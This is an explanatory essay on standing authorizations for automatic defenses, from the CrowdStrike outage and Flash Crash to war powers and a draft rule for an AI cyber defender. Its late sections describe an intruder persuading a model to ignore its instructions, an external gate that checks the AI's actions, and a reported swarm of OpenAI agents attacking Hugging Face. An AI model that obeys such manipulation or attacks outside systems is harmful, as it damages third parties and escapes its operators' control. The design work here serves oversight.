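CrowdStrike sells security software that detects and blocks attacks on business computers. Customers who installed it also let the company send new detection rules whenever it saw a new kind of attack, which amounted to a standing authorization. On July 19, 2024, the company sent out rules for detecting attackers who misuse the channels that Windows programs use to communicate, and the file crashed the computers it was meant to protect.

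CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to new rules that required the software to examine 21 pieces of data, although it supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. The same mismatch had been harmless in earlier rules because their 21st entry was a wildcard, which accepts anything without reading the data. The test cases also used wildcards there. A separate program that checked new files was written as if all 21 pieces would be available, so it approved the file.

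Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. TRT World's *Faulty CrowdStrike update affected 8.5M Windows devices* (2024) reported that they belonged to organizations many people depend on, and that the crash grounded flights, took broadcasters off air and cut customers off from banking and healthcare services. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not fix computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. It took ten days for about 99% of the software's Windows installations to come back online.

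### Five tests before release

The easiest test is replay: running the rule on records of past events and counting how often it would have acted. The utility could run its software on two years of relay commands and have engineers review every case in which it would have isolated a segment. Even if the software raises no false alarms in n harmless events, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean events, that ceiling is 0.1%. At that rate, only one alarm in eleven was real in the earlier error test, where one contact in 10,000 was hostile. Lowering the ceiling to 0.01% would take 30,000 clean events.

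Replay also uses old data, so the next step is to run the software on live events without letting it act. People keep making the decisions, and afterwards someone compares their choices with what the software would have done. Disagreements deserve the most attention, since either side may have been wrong. If a substation suffers one real attack in five years, a three-month trial will probably include none, so the trial mainly measures false alarms. Engineers have to stage attacks to find out whether the software would catch them.

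A staged release then starts the system in only a few places. CrowdStrike did not do this with the faulty file. It now sends new rules to a small group of machines, collects data on their effects, and either moves to a larger group or reverses the change. It also lets customers choose when and where they receive these updates. If the July 2024 release had started with 1% of the affected devices and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million. But staging makes everyone else wait longer for protection. An hour's delay would have done little harm in July 2024, but it could matter when an attack is already spreading.

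Knight released its code in stages but still failed because nobody checked the servers between stages. The SEC thought a simple check by a second technician could have caught the missed server.

The fourth test checks the stop control. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a malfunctioning router from the market, so its staff tried to diagnose the fault while the router kept trading. Staff should be able to stop a system without knowing what went wrong. The people on duty should practice stopping the real system while someone times them, and check that the control still works when the system has failed. For example, a utility's stop control does not work if the only way to reconnect a substation is through the network its software has just isolated.

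Finally, a team that did not write the rule should try to trigger it with harmless actions and get past it with harmful ones. The CrowdStrike tests missed the fault partly because the company's own people had chosen the 12 automated test cases. In C4ISRNET (2020), Jan Kallberg of the Army Cyber Institute supports authorizing responses in advance, but warns that defenders build their attack scenarios from their own picture of their systems, including the parts they wrongly believe to be secure.

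### Deceiving the trigger

The error test assumed that harmless events happen at a rate unrelated to the rule. An opponent can change that rate. Suppose software that normally raises 99 real alarms and 1,000 false ones also receives 9,000 decoys, each of which sets off an alarm. The share of alarms that are real drops from about 9% to about 1%, though the software is no worse than before.

An opponent might also try to trigger the defense against someone else. If an intruder sends hostile commands through a hospital's computers, a defense that blocks the apparent source will cut off the hospital. The utility's rule is safer in this respect because it isolates the utility's own equipment and doesn't depend on knowing who the attacker is. A rule that acts on outsiders needs better evidence of where the attack came from, or a list of parties it may never block.

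A patient opponent can instead stay just below the trigger. Kallberg expects automated attackers to probe a defense until they learn what sets it off. An intruder who can see whether the software has reacted can locate a threshold between 0 and 100 to within one point in seven tries, by halving the possible range each time. Repeated near misses are suspicious, though, so the rule can send them to a person even when none of them would justify an automatic response. Delaying any visible reaction also slows probing, but only works where the defender can tolerate the delay.

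Decoys can also use up a defense's limited resources. In the invented example, the destroyer's rule allowed two interceptors per contact and eight in total, so four cheap drones that flew like missiles would exhaust the allowance before the real attack arrived. Without the total limit, decoys could empty the launchers. The crew needs a reserve that the automatic rule can't use and that only a person can release. Attention is limited too, and operators who have dismissed a hundred decoys may stop looking closely at the next alarm.

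### Publishing the rule or hiding it

Keeping the trigger secret makes these deceptions harder, but it also prevents courts and voters from judging the rule and bystanders from avoiding setting it off by accident. Kallberg's argument about probing weakens the case for secrecy, because an attacker who keeps testing the defense eventually learns the rule. A hospital or a contractor has no reason to probe, so over time the rule may stay hidden mainly from the people it could harm by mistake.

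Cryptographers have long followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An authorization can't fully meet that standard, since a threshold is easier to work out than a key. But the institution can measure how much it relies on secrecy by running the hostile trial twice, once with a team that knows nothing about the rule and once with a team that has read it. If both get through equally often, secrecy protects very little and the institution might as well publish the rule. If the informed team does much better, the rule is weak against anyone who learns it from a leak or by probing, so it needs repair even if the institution keeps it secret.

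Some disclosure can be limited to the people affected. CrowdStrike now offers release notes with details of each update to its customers, whose computers had crashed, although an attacker could presumably get the notes too.

### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, automatic systems that mostly worked as designed helped bring down the American stock market for a few minutes. Prices were already down because of worries about Greece's debts. According to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a mutual fund company then used an automatic program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a falling market.

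| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The selling program started |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had been buying, began to sell as well |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange paused trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and futures prices steadied and then rose |
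| 2:47 | The Dow reached its low, 9.16% below the previous day's close |

The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold few contracts for long, were passing the same contracts back and forth. If that raised volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the program's target rose from 900 to 4,500, even though no new buyer had appeared. The program finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours.

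*The Flash Crash*, a study of the futures exchange's own trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and that they traded the same way as on the three days before, although more than 80% of the US retail financial advisers in a June 2010 survey mainly blamed computers and high-frequency trading. The traders' usual behavior still added to the volume that the program was following. Testing either system alone, or replaying earlier days, would probably have found nothing wrong.

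The pause came from a safeguard that briefly halts futures trading when waiting orders threaten to push the price too far. In a statement on the regulators' report, CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, said those five seconds let traders enter and change orders, which led to the recovery. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the timing supports it. The selling program also kept running after the pause while prices rose, so the change must have come mostly from the buyers. An advisory committee to the two regulators agreed that the pause had worked well but thought five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

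The pause covered only futures. Many firms that trade shares had set their systems to stop when prices moved too fast. That was prudent for each firm, but when many stopped together, few buyers were left. Sell orders then met "stub quotes," placeholder offers at prices nobody expects to trade at. *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (Schapiro, 2010), the SEC chairman's testimony to senators, describes a stock that opened above $40 and traded at a penny. The exchanges later cancelled trades in 326 securities, about 70% of them funds that trade like shares.

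Schapiro initially suspected that differences between the exchanges' rules had made the shortage worse. When a share moved sharply, the NYSE switched it from automatic trading to a slower auction to attract more buyers. The other exchanges kept trading automatically, so sell orders could go to exchanges that had fewer buyers, and the price kept falling there. Just before the steepest fall, Nasdaq also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, another exchange, because it believed Arca's systems were faulty. Arca denied this. A seller's computer could therefore miss buyers who were still in the market.

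Some disputed that the NYSE's slow mode had done harm, since it may also have drawn in buyers, and the regulators' final report put more weight on the firms that withdrew. Still, the regulators wanted a common rule because a pause on one exchange doesn't stop orders from going elsewhere. The exchanges first proposed a five-minute trading pause, on every exchange at once, for any S&P 500 stock that moved more than 10% in five minutes. The later Limit Up-Limit Down bands replaced the NYSE's slow mode over the exchange's objections, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures*.

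A shared trigger did not prevent every problem. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports that the price bands set off more than 1,000 halts in 327 exchange-traded products in August 2015, and that the SEC held NYSE Arca's own rules partly responsible for the turmoil.

### Two automatic defenses facing each other

In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre argues that autonomous weapons could cause a "flash war", much as trading algorithms can cause a flash crash. Each side's machines would respond to the other's faster than people could follow, and the fighting could spread before either government had decided on it. Markets have authorities that can halt trading and cancel the worst trades afterwards, but rival armed forces have no such authority over them and can't undo a strike.

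The danger depends on whether one side's response looks like an attack to the other. If each response has a probability q of setting off the next, a single false alarm leads on average to 1/(1 − q) responses in total. That is two if q is 50%, ten if it is 90%, and 100 if it is 99%. At one response a second, 100 responses take less than two minutes. The danger also depends on whether the responses get stronger or weaker. If each is 20% stronger than the last, the eleventh is about six times as strong as the first, but if each is 20% weaker, it is only about a tenth as strong.

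For this reason, Scharre's argument applies much better to some defenses than to others. A gun that destroys a missile a mile from the ship gives the other side's machines little to respond to, unlike an automatic strike on the launcher. Missiles and aircraft also take minutes to arrive, which leaves people some chance to step in. The comparison with the market is closest in computer networks, where detection and response can both take milliseconds.

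The evidence from games is limited. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the US research organization RAND, describes a wargame in which human players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces. Some chose higher settings to signal resolve, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The game shows how an unintended war might start, but one exploratory game can't show how likely that is, and its designers had to assume how the machines would behave.

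An institution can test its defense by running it in simulation against a copy of itself, and then against copies with more aggressive settings. If the two keep setting each other off, the response is too easy to mistake for an attack. A real rival's system may follow different rules, so the authorization should also cap the total number of responses. After five in an hour, for example, the software might have to wait for a person's approval before taking further action against an outside system. An opponent could trigger all five on purpose, so the cap should not apply to measures inside the defender's own network, such as keeping a segment isolated.

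## Reviewing, renewing and ending the authorization

Tests before release show how an authorization works when it is new, but ten years later it may permit things that nobody approved, even if its wording has not changed. This widening, or drift, takes five main forms, each with a sign that a reviewer can look for.

| Kind of drift | What happens | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Wider scope | The holder acts against targets or in places that the grantor did not have in mind | The record of uses includes a target or place missing from the original text |
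| More holders | People or systems outside the original grant gain the power to act | More people or accounts can set off the response than the grantor approved |
| Lower threshold in practice | The holder acts on weaker evidence under the same wording | Responses become more frequent while confirmed attacks do not |
| Emergency mode becomes the default | A setting meant for rare danger stays on | The mode is on for a growing share of the year |
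| Survival after its reason has gone | The authorization outlasts the danger it addressed | Nobody can show that the original reason still holds |

An up-to-date list of who held nuclear authority would have shown whether the major in South Korea whom Ellsberg described had it. A lowered threshold for responding is harder to detect, because responses also become more frequent when attackers try more often.

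Lack of use is poor evidence that the reason for an authorization is gone. The market-wide trading halt went unused from 1997 until exchanges needed it in 2020. A better test is whether the stated reason is still true. In 1957 Congress authorized force to protect Middle Eastern countries from states under the control of "international communism." No president has invoked that law, according to the Office of Sen. Mike Lee's *Lee, Kaine, Paul, and Merkley Introduce Bipartisan Repeal of 1957 Authorization*, but it was still in force in July 2026.

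### The 2001 authorization

On September 14, 2001, three days after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force. It lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those he determines "planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks, or harbored the people who did. According to FCNL (2025), a Quaker lobbying group, Congress meant al-Qaeda and the Taliban, which had sheltered al-Qaeda in Afghanistan.

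The law has a grantor, a holder, a trigger and a permitted response, but it lacks most of the other parts of a complete authorization. A law professor quoted by The Washington Times (2025) points out that the law has no expiry date or geographical limits. The president also decides whether the trigger condition is met.

Government lawyers extended the 2001 authorization in steps. They borrowed the idea of a co-belligerent from the law of war, meaning a group that joins a war on one side and so becomes a lawful target for the other. In 2012 Jeh Johnson, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, defined an "associated force" as an organized armed group that had entered the fight alongside al-Qaeda and was a co-belligerent against the United States or its coalition partners. The phrase does not appear in the 2001 text, but Congress used it in a 2011 detention law, and federal courts accepted similar reasoning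 in Guantánamo Bay detention cases.

On this basis the executive fought al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen and al-Shabaab in Somalia. At first it treated only al-Shabaab members with al-Qaeda ties as covered, but in 2016 it extended the authorization to the whole group.

Applying the 2001 law to the Islamic State (ISIS) required a further argument, because ISIS had publicly broken with al-Qaeda in 2014. The Obama administration argued that ISIS was the former al-Qaeda in Iraq, which US forces had been fighting for a decade, and that a quarrel between leaders did not end the authority to fight it. An Army captain challenged this in court in 2016, but the judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the law covered ISIS.

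FCNL counts operations in at least 19 countries under the "associated forces" reading. The Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal, Massie Lead Bipartisan Effort to Repeal 2001 AUMF, End Forever Wars* (2025) counts more than half a dozen groups, some with negligible or no ties to the September 11 attackers. Both organizations want the law repealed, but the government's own arguments also show the link to the attacks weakening at each step, from the attackers to their allies and then to a former branch that had become their rival.

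The executive's defense is that the threat had changed. Al-Qaeda scattered after 2001 and formed branches elsewhere, and new members replaced those US forces killed. If a president had to return to Congress whenever a group split or changed its name, an enemy could escape the law by doing either. Obama asked Congress for a separate ISIS authorization with a three-year limit in February 2015, but Congress never voted on it.

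This defense is convincing for al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, which tried to blow up an American airliner in 2009. It is much weaker for ISIS, which was fighting al-Qaeda's branch in Syria. A changed threat can be a good reason for a new authorization, but it does not mean that Congress approved one in 2001. The time test doesn't help the executive either, because the campaign against ISIS lasted for years, which left plenty of time for a vote.

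Attempts to replace or repeal the 2001 law have failed. Representative Gregory Meeks proposed a narrower authority limited to preapproved "terrorist hot spots," but it gained little support, according to The Washington Times. Congress did repeal the 1991 and 2002 authorizations for war with Iraq. ArcaMax, a news site, reports that the House voted for repeal several times and the Senate did so in 2023, but the repeal became law only as part of the annual defense bill that President Donald Trump signed on December 18, 2025. It did not affect the far more sweeping 2001 law, as Task & Purpose had pointed out before the vote.

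Two days before that signing, Jayapal and Thomas Massie introduced the *Sunset for the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force Act* (2025) in the U.S. Congress, which would repeal the 2001 law. The bill went to a House committee, and the congressional record listed no further action by September 2026. The Iraq authorizations were probably easier to end because current operations did not depend on them. Operations still rely on the 2001 law, so repealing it would force Congress to decide which of them to continue.

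### The National Emergencies Act

The 1976 National Emergencies Act requires the reviews that the 2001 authorization lacks. A president who declares a national emergency gains access to special powers in other laws. In the early 1970s a Senate committee set out to study the one emergency it knew of, which President Truman had declared in 1950 against "communist imperialism." The committee found four in force, including one that President Nixon had declared over a postal strike.

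The act ended the powers based on the old emergencies and set two checks on new ones. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the 90 days before its anniversary. Every six months, each house of Congress "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending it, according to the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. A supporter told the House in 1975 that Congress was deliberately forcing itself to "come to grips periodically" with emergencies.

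Congress hardly ever held these reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) found that a Senate committee reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1979 and 1980, with no public record of another review until a House member proposed ending an emergency in the 2005–2006 Congress. Both chambers appear to treat a vote under the clause as optional. By February 2025, members had introduced 16 resolutions to end an emergency. One became law, ending the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, about a month before the Biden administration had planned to end it.

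The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 24, 2026. Presidents had declared or renewed 47 of them within the preceding year, and 24 of those were more than ten years old. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives 48. The number depends on the date and on whether one counts orders that presidents have neither renewed nor ended. With 47 in force, each chamber would have to conduct 94 reviews a year, two for each emergency.

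The oldest emergency, over Iran, dates from November 1979, so the United States has been in a declared emergency every day since. In 2014 President Obama ended the substantive provisions of a 2003 order on Iraq, but presidents have kept renewing the emergency behind it, most recently in May 2026, perhaps because a later order had widened its scope. Many old emergencies support financial sanctions, and ending one could release property that the government still wants to keep frozen.

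Presidents have also declared new emergencies more often. WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* counts 14 under George W. Bush and 12 under Obama, in eight years each, then 13 in Trump's first term and 11 under Biden. The Brennan Center lists 11 more in the first 17 months of Trump's second term, or nearly eight a year, compared with fewer than two a year under Bush and Obama. The counts can't show whether the world became more dangerous or presidents accepted weaker reasons. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) argues that the reasons became weaker. It cites the energy emergency of January 2025, which Trump justified by a shortage of energy while his administration was blocking wind projects. He renewed it a year later without further explanation.

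The review was originally stronger. In 1976 a simple majority in both chambers could end an emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that legislative vetoes of this kind were unconstitutional, so the president can now veto a resolution ending an emergency. Overriding that veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so 34 senators can keep the emergency in force.

The House also avoided voting at all. In 2025 it adopted rules under which days "shall not constitute a calendar day" for the act's deadlines, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules*. This protected the emergencies Trump had used to impose tariffs from a vote. The block ended in February 2026, when the House rejected an extension. The next day the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind his tariffs on Canada, according to the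 Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump’s Canada Tariffs*. Overriding a veto would have taken 287 of those 430 votes.

Later that month the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs because the emergency law did not authorize them. Courts can enforce the limits of a power, but they often refuse to decide whether an emergency exists. Diamond notes that nearly 100 legal provisions become available through an emergency declaration alone, which leaves a judge little to check.

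### What the remedies cost

An authorization with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it, and sometimes one does end. A national emergency over Russian uranium expired in 2013, although the president had already declared another that protected the same property. Expiry works much less well when holders renew their own authorizations, as presidents do under the 1976 act. The trial period for trading halts worked better because the SEC could refuse to make the rule permanent until the exchanges added reviews.

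The holder of an authorization also must not control when it expires. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president 60 days to end hostilities that Congress has not authorized. During the 2026 war with Iran, President Trump's administration argued that a ceasefire had stopped the 60-day count, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers* (2026). Zengerle's *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (2026) reported that both chambers voted in June to direct him to withdraw US forces. The White House said the vote had "no significance," according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). A utility can avoid such arguments if the access credentials it gives its software stop working on the expiry date.

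If a different body had to approve renewals, an authorization would end unless that body acted. Under the bill described in the Office of Rep. Steve Cohen's *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), an emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The bill would also require Congress to approve each yearly renewal, according to the Office of Rep. Chip Roy's *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026). A majority in either chamber could then end an emergency by declining to approve it. Congress has not enacted the bill, so there is no evidence of how it would work in practice. The drawback is that the other body may fail to act for reasons unrelated to the danger, as Congress did with Obama's ISIS proposal.

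Requiring reports on how an authority is used takes little effort, but the requirement is easy to ignore. Presidents have neglected the emergency act's requirement to report spending, according to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. The executive must also report every six months on where it uses force under the 2001 authorization, but parts of those reports are secret, according to PolicyRisk, an anonymous website. By contrast, the exchanges wrote a detailed report on the March 2020 trading halts for a regulator that could withhold permission. A missing report should therefore suspend the authority. Reports take staff time, and a careless one could reveal the trigger to an attacker.

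An independent auditor can find problems that the holder of an authorization overlooks or hides, as the Pentagon's inspector general did with the counter-drone rules. But finding a problem doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. The Pentagon's testing office reported weak Patriot training three times. An audit therefore needs a deadline for fixing the problems it finds and someone who can withdraw the authorization if the holder misses that deadline. Audits also cost money and give more people access to secrets.

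Automatic suspension after an error means no one has to decide under pressure whether the error was serious enough to justify it. But suspension weakens the defense when an attack may still be under way, a risk the Air Force took when it restricted Patriot launches in 2003. An opponent could also provoke an error to switch the defense off. It is safer to suspend only the part that failed and fall back on a milder response or on human approval.

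A named official who must defend each renewal can notice problems that routine renewal would miss, as Clark Clifford did with the nuclear orders in 1968. But that is only one case, and the next official may be less careful. The official also has a reason to renew, since people will blame whoever let an authorization lapse before an attack but rarely whoever renewed one needlessly. The written case for renewal should therefore state what evidence would lead the official to end the authorization.

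All these remedies can leave a gap. The Brennan Center notes that one of the Iran emergencies technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because a president had renewed it early, in January 2017, and his successor did not give notice until March 2018. If a utility faces one serious attack every five years at a random time, the chance of an attack during a two-month gap is about 3%. An intruder who knows the expiry date can raise that chance by waiting for it.

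The utility can reduce this risk by deciding on renewal a month early and starting the new term on the old expiry date. If an attack is under way on the last day, a duty manager could extend the permission once, for 72 hours and for reversible responses only. The evidence of an attack should come from outside the software that holds the authority, and a second extension should require a board vote. Otherwise, extensions could become the default.

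### A review checklist

The dates and thresholds below suit the utility's rule, which expires on December 31. A navy or an exchange would need different ones but could ask the same questions.

| Question | Date | Data source | Threshold for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the scope widened? | First Monday of each month | Log of responses, compared with the approved text | One response against a target or by a method not in the text: stop that use |
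| Are there more holders? | First day of each quarter | Records of who and what can activate the response | One person or account not on the approved list: remove it the same day |
| Has the threshold dropped? | First day of each quarter | Isolations per million commands, and engineers' verdict on each isolation | Twice the rate at the last approval with no rise in confirmed attacks: require human approval |
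| Is emergency mode becoming normal? | Every Monday while it is on | Log of mode changes | Seven days in a row, or 30 days in a year: the board must vote to continue |
| Was a response wrong? | Within 24 hours of each response | Incident report and customer outage records | One wrongful response that cut off customers: suspend that response until an engineer finds the cause |
| Did the holder report its uses? | January 15 and July 15 | Use report sent to the regulator | Seven days late: suspend the authorization |
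| Does an outsider agree with the records? | October 1 | Auditor's check of 50 logged events, including near misses | One event the auditor cannot explain, or a finding still open after 90 days: no renewal |
| Does the reason still hold? | November 1 | Named officer's written case and threat reports from outside the utility | No supporting evidence from the past 12 months: let the authorization expire |
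| Has a different body renewed it? | December 1 | Recorded vote of the utility's board | No majority by December 31: return to case-by-case approval |

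## Writing an authorization for an AI defender

The utility uses its checklist to compare every response with the text the board approved. If an AI chooses among responses, that text has to limit all the choices the AI could make and still apply after the next software update.

### Bounding a set of choices

Suppose the AI can leave each of 20 office computers connected, filter its traffic, or cut it off. That makes 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. The board can't examine each one, but it can set bounds that every combination must meet, such as keeping at least half of each department's computers connected. It should then decide whether it could accept the worst combination the bounds allow, because the AI may choose it. Such bounds also guard against harmful sequences of actions, because they apply whatever order the AI acts in.

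Yazdinejad and colleagues call such a set of bounds an "autonomy envelope." It lists the actions the system may take and the equipment it may never alter, sets time limits that only a human can extend, and names a safe state for the system to enter if its sensors fail. Their ban on altering safety equipment has an exception for "emergency authority." A drafter should define that exception very narrowly, because an intruder could otherwise stage an emergency to get the protection relays altered.

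Under their scheme, the system must ask a human or restrict itself if the response has lasted too long, confidence is too low, the estimated risk is too high, or the response would affect outsiders. Letting any one of these tests trigger a call is cautious, but it increases the number of needless calls. If each of the four tests wrongly triggers a call to a human in 5% of cases, independently of the others, at least one does so in about 18.5% of cases. With 40 alarms a week, that means about seven needless calls, so the utility should measure the error rate of the whole rule as well as of each threshold.

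Confidence is the weakest of the four measures if it is the model's own estimate. Engineers should check that about 95% of the alarms given 95% confidence are real, and repeat the check after every update.

Updates also make it unclear what the board has approved. Yazdinejad and colleagues want the logs to record which version of the model and of the policy produced each action. That helps investigators afterwards but doesn't stop an untested version from acting. A stricter rule would grant the authority to one tested version. Any new version could raise alarms but not act on them until the utility had replayed past events through it. "Version" has to include the model's instructions, tools and detection rules, because the CrowdStrike failure came from a file of new rules. A utility that rents its model online also needs a contract that lets it keep the tested version, since the vendor could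 otherwise replace it.

### Enforcing permission outside the model

The utility could write all these bounds into the AI's instructions, but an intruder who can persuade a model that an attack is an exercise can probably persuade it to ignore an instruction. In his Modern War Institute commentary, Oktenli therefore proposes a separate mechanism that checks the authority at the point of action. The intruder's arguments never reach it, and designers can anchor it in hardware that the AI does not control. At the utility, this "gate" could work as follows:

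1. The AI sends the gate a request that names the computers, the action, its duration and the alarm behind it.
2. The gate, a small program with fixed rules, reads the sensors itself to check that the trigger has occurred.
3. It compares the request with the permitted actions, the protected equipment and the number of responses left for the day.
4. If everything fits, the gate sends the command to the network switches and starts a timer. The AI never has the password to the switches.
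5. The gate records the request, the evidence and the result in a log that the AI can't alter.

An intruder who has completely deceived the AI still can't use it to cut off the control room. But the gate can't check whether a permitted choice is sensible, and a deceived AI could do nothing while malware spreads. The gate therefore needs its own fixed response for when the trigger occurs and the AI sends no request. Its code must also stay small enough for engineers to check every line, and changing it should take two people.

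Oktenli would make the system wait for authorization before any high-stakes action and abort if it does not arrive in time. This is right for a missile strike, but doing nothing may be the more harmful default for an infected computer. If malware doubles its reach every five minutes, one infected computer becomes 64 in the half hour an engineer might take to respond. The utility can therefore let the gate isolate a single computer by default and still refuse anything on the protected list unless a person approves it.

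Oktenli also proposes that the machine's freedom depend on what it is about to affect, which is consistent with this split. His proposal and the autonomy envelope are both designs without reported test results.

### Who may do what in 2026

Private defenders already isolate computers and block traffic automatically. Microsoft's Defender software, for example, can cut a compromised computer off from others on the network and disable a stolen account. This is fairly simple legally, because a company can decide who or what may disconnect the computers it owns.

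The attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, suggests that a victim can't count on the attacker's operator to stop an attack in time. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and press accounts, a swarm of OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack on July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. The week's delay includes the time it took to work out whose agents they were, so it does not measure how fast Hugging Face could have blocked them.

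Military operations in other people's networks need different authority, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover cyberspace capabilities. Under a 2018 US law, if the president or the defense secretary determines that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of attacks in cyberspace, they may authorize US Cyber Command to disrupt the campaign in foreign networks. The list of countries is permanent, but a person still has to decide that a campaign exists. The policy on how far commanders may delegate such decisions is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether any of this authority extends to software. Congress has also told the Pentagon to develop standard ways of assessing AI models, according to Oktenli, but assessing a model before deployment does not replace checking its permission when it acts.

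In February 2026, the Pentagon moved to label the AI developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought contract exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The Pentagon feared that the company's model might refuse to cooperate during operations, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). A California court ruled for Anthropic in August, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in September, and on November 18 the government urged the full appeals court not to rehear the case, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

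Since October 1, 2026, Japanese law has allowed the police and the Self-Defense Forces, the country's military, to break into a server that is about to be used in an attack and neutralize it, for example by deleting the malicious program. Police handle most cases and work jointly with the military on grave ones, according to Jiji Press's *能動サイバー防御、きょう開始* (2026). The National Security Council, which the prime minister chairs, meets if necessary. An independent commission led by a former chief of the Sapporo High Court gives the final permission, according to The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*.

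Japan's normal procedure is therefore case-by-case approval, but in urgent cases the law lets officers who have no time to obtain the commission's approval act first and notify it afterwards. This exception works as a standing authorization, and it shares a weakness with Eisenhower's instructions of the 1950s, because the holder judges whether there is time to ask. The commission could check that judgment by recording how long its ordinary approvals take and comparing this with the time officers had in each urgent case. If approvals usually take three hours and officers had known of the threat for a day, the case was not urgent.

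The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* considers the commission's effectiveness and independence unclear. Approval may not be the slowest step, however. Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) expects the main constraint to be connecting scattered signs of an attack quickly enough to act on them. The government's new powers to collect and analyze communications data do not begin until November 2027, so until then it has to rely more on company reports, which critical infrastructure operators must now file.

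In Japan, officials hold these powers. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* explains that the powers came from a companion bill that revised 18 laws, including those governing police duties and the Self-Defense Forces. Software may help the officials find a server, but the commission approves the actions they take against it.

### A complete draft

The utility's own office computers are an easier case. The draft below covers 2,000 of them and fills in all six parts. The numbers are invented, and a real utility would set them from its own records.

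| Part | Text of the authorization |
|---|---|
| Grantor | The utility's board, advised by its chief engineer and head of security. |
| Holder | Version 4.2 of the AI defender, with its current instructions, tools and detection rules, acting only through the gate. Any other version may raise alarms but not act. |
| Trigger | Within five minutes, a sensor on a computer reports that a program is altering files at more than ten times that computer's usual peak rate, and a separate network sensor reports that the same computer has tried to reach at least ten computers it had not contacted in the past month. |
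| Permitted response | The AI may isolate that computer and up to 19 others that it contacted in the past hour. If no request arrives within ten seconds, the gate isolates the first computer alone. |
| Limits | Office computers only, and never the control room, the telephones or the protection relays. No more than 20 computers and 30 minutes per trigger, and ten triggers a day. No second isolation of a computer until an engineer has examined it. At least half of each department stays connected. No deleting files, installing patches or acting outside the utility's network. |
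| Expiry and review | Expires December 31. An engineer reviews every response within 30 minutes, and the board reviews all of them each quarter. A wrongful isolation that cuts off customers suspends the permission. |

The trigger uses two different kinds of sensor so that one fault is less likely to cause a false reading in both. A nightly backup also alters files quickly, but it would not normally contact ten unfamiliar computers. The AI has no part in deciding whether the trigger has occurred. It chooses only which neighboring computers to isolate, and it can choose none.

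The draft forbids patching because a patch remains after the emergency and may fail on every computer that receives it. The Cipher Brief reports that AI tools have begun to write patches for the flaws they find and send the patches to a person for review. Isolating the computer reduces the danger while someone reviews the patch.

If most triggers are real, automatically reconnecting the computers after 30 minutes would usually put an infected one back on the network. The engineer on duty can extend the isolation, which is then a person's decision about a known case. If nobody has answered by the time limit, the gate should give the computers a filtered connection, through which staff can use the central servers but cannot reach one another's computers. Malware could still damage files on those servers, so the utility needs recent backups that can't be altered from the office network. Reviewing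 40 triggers a week at 15 minutes each takes ten hours, but someone has to be on call at all times.

### What the draft could cost

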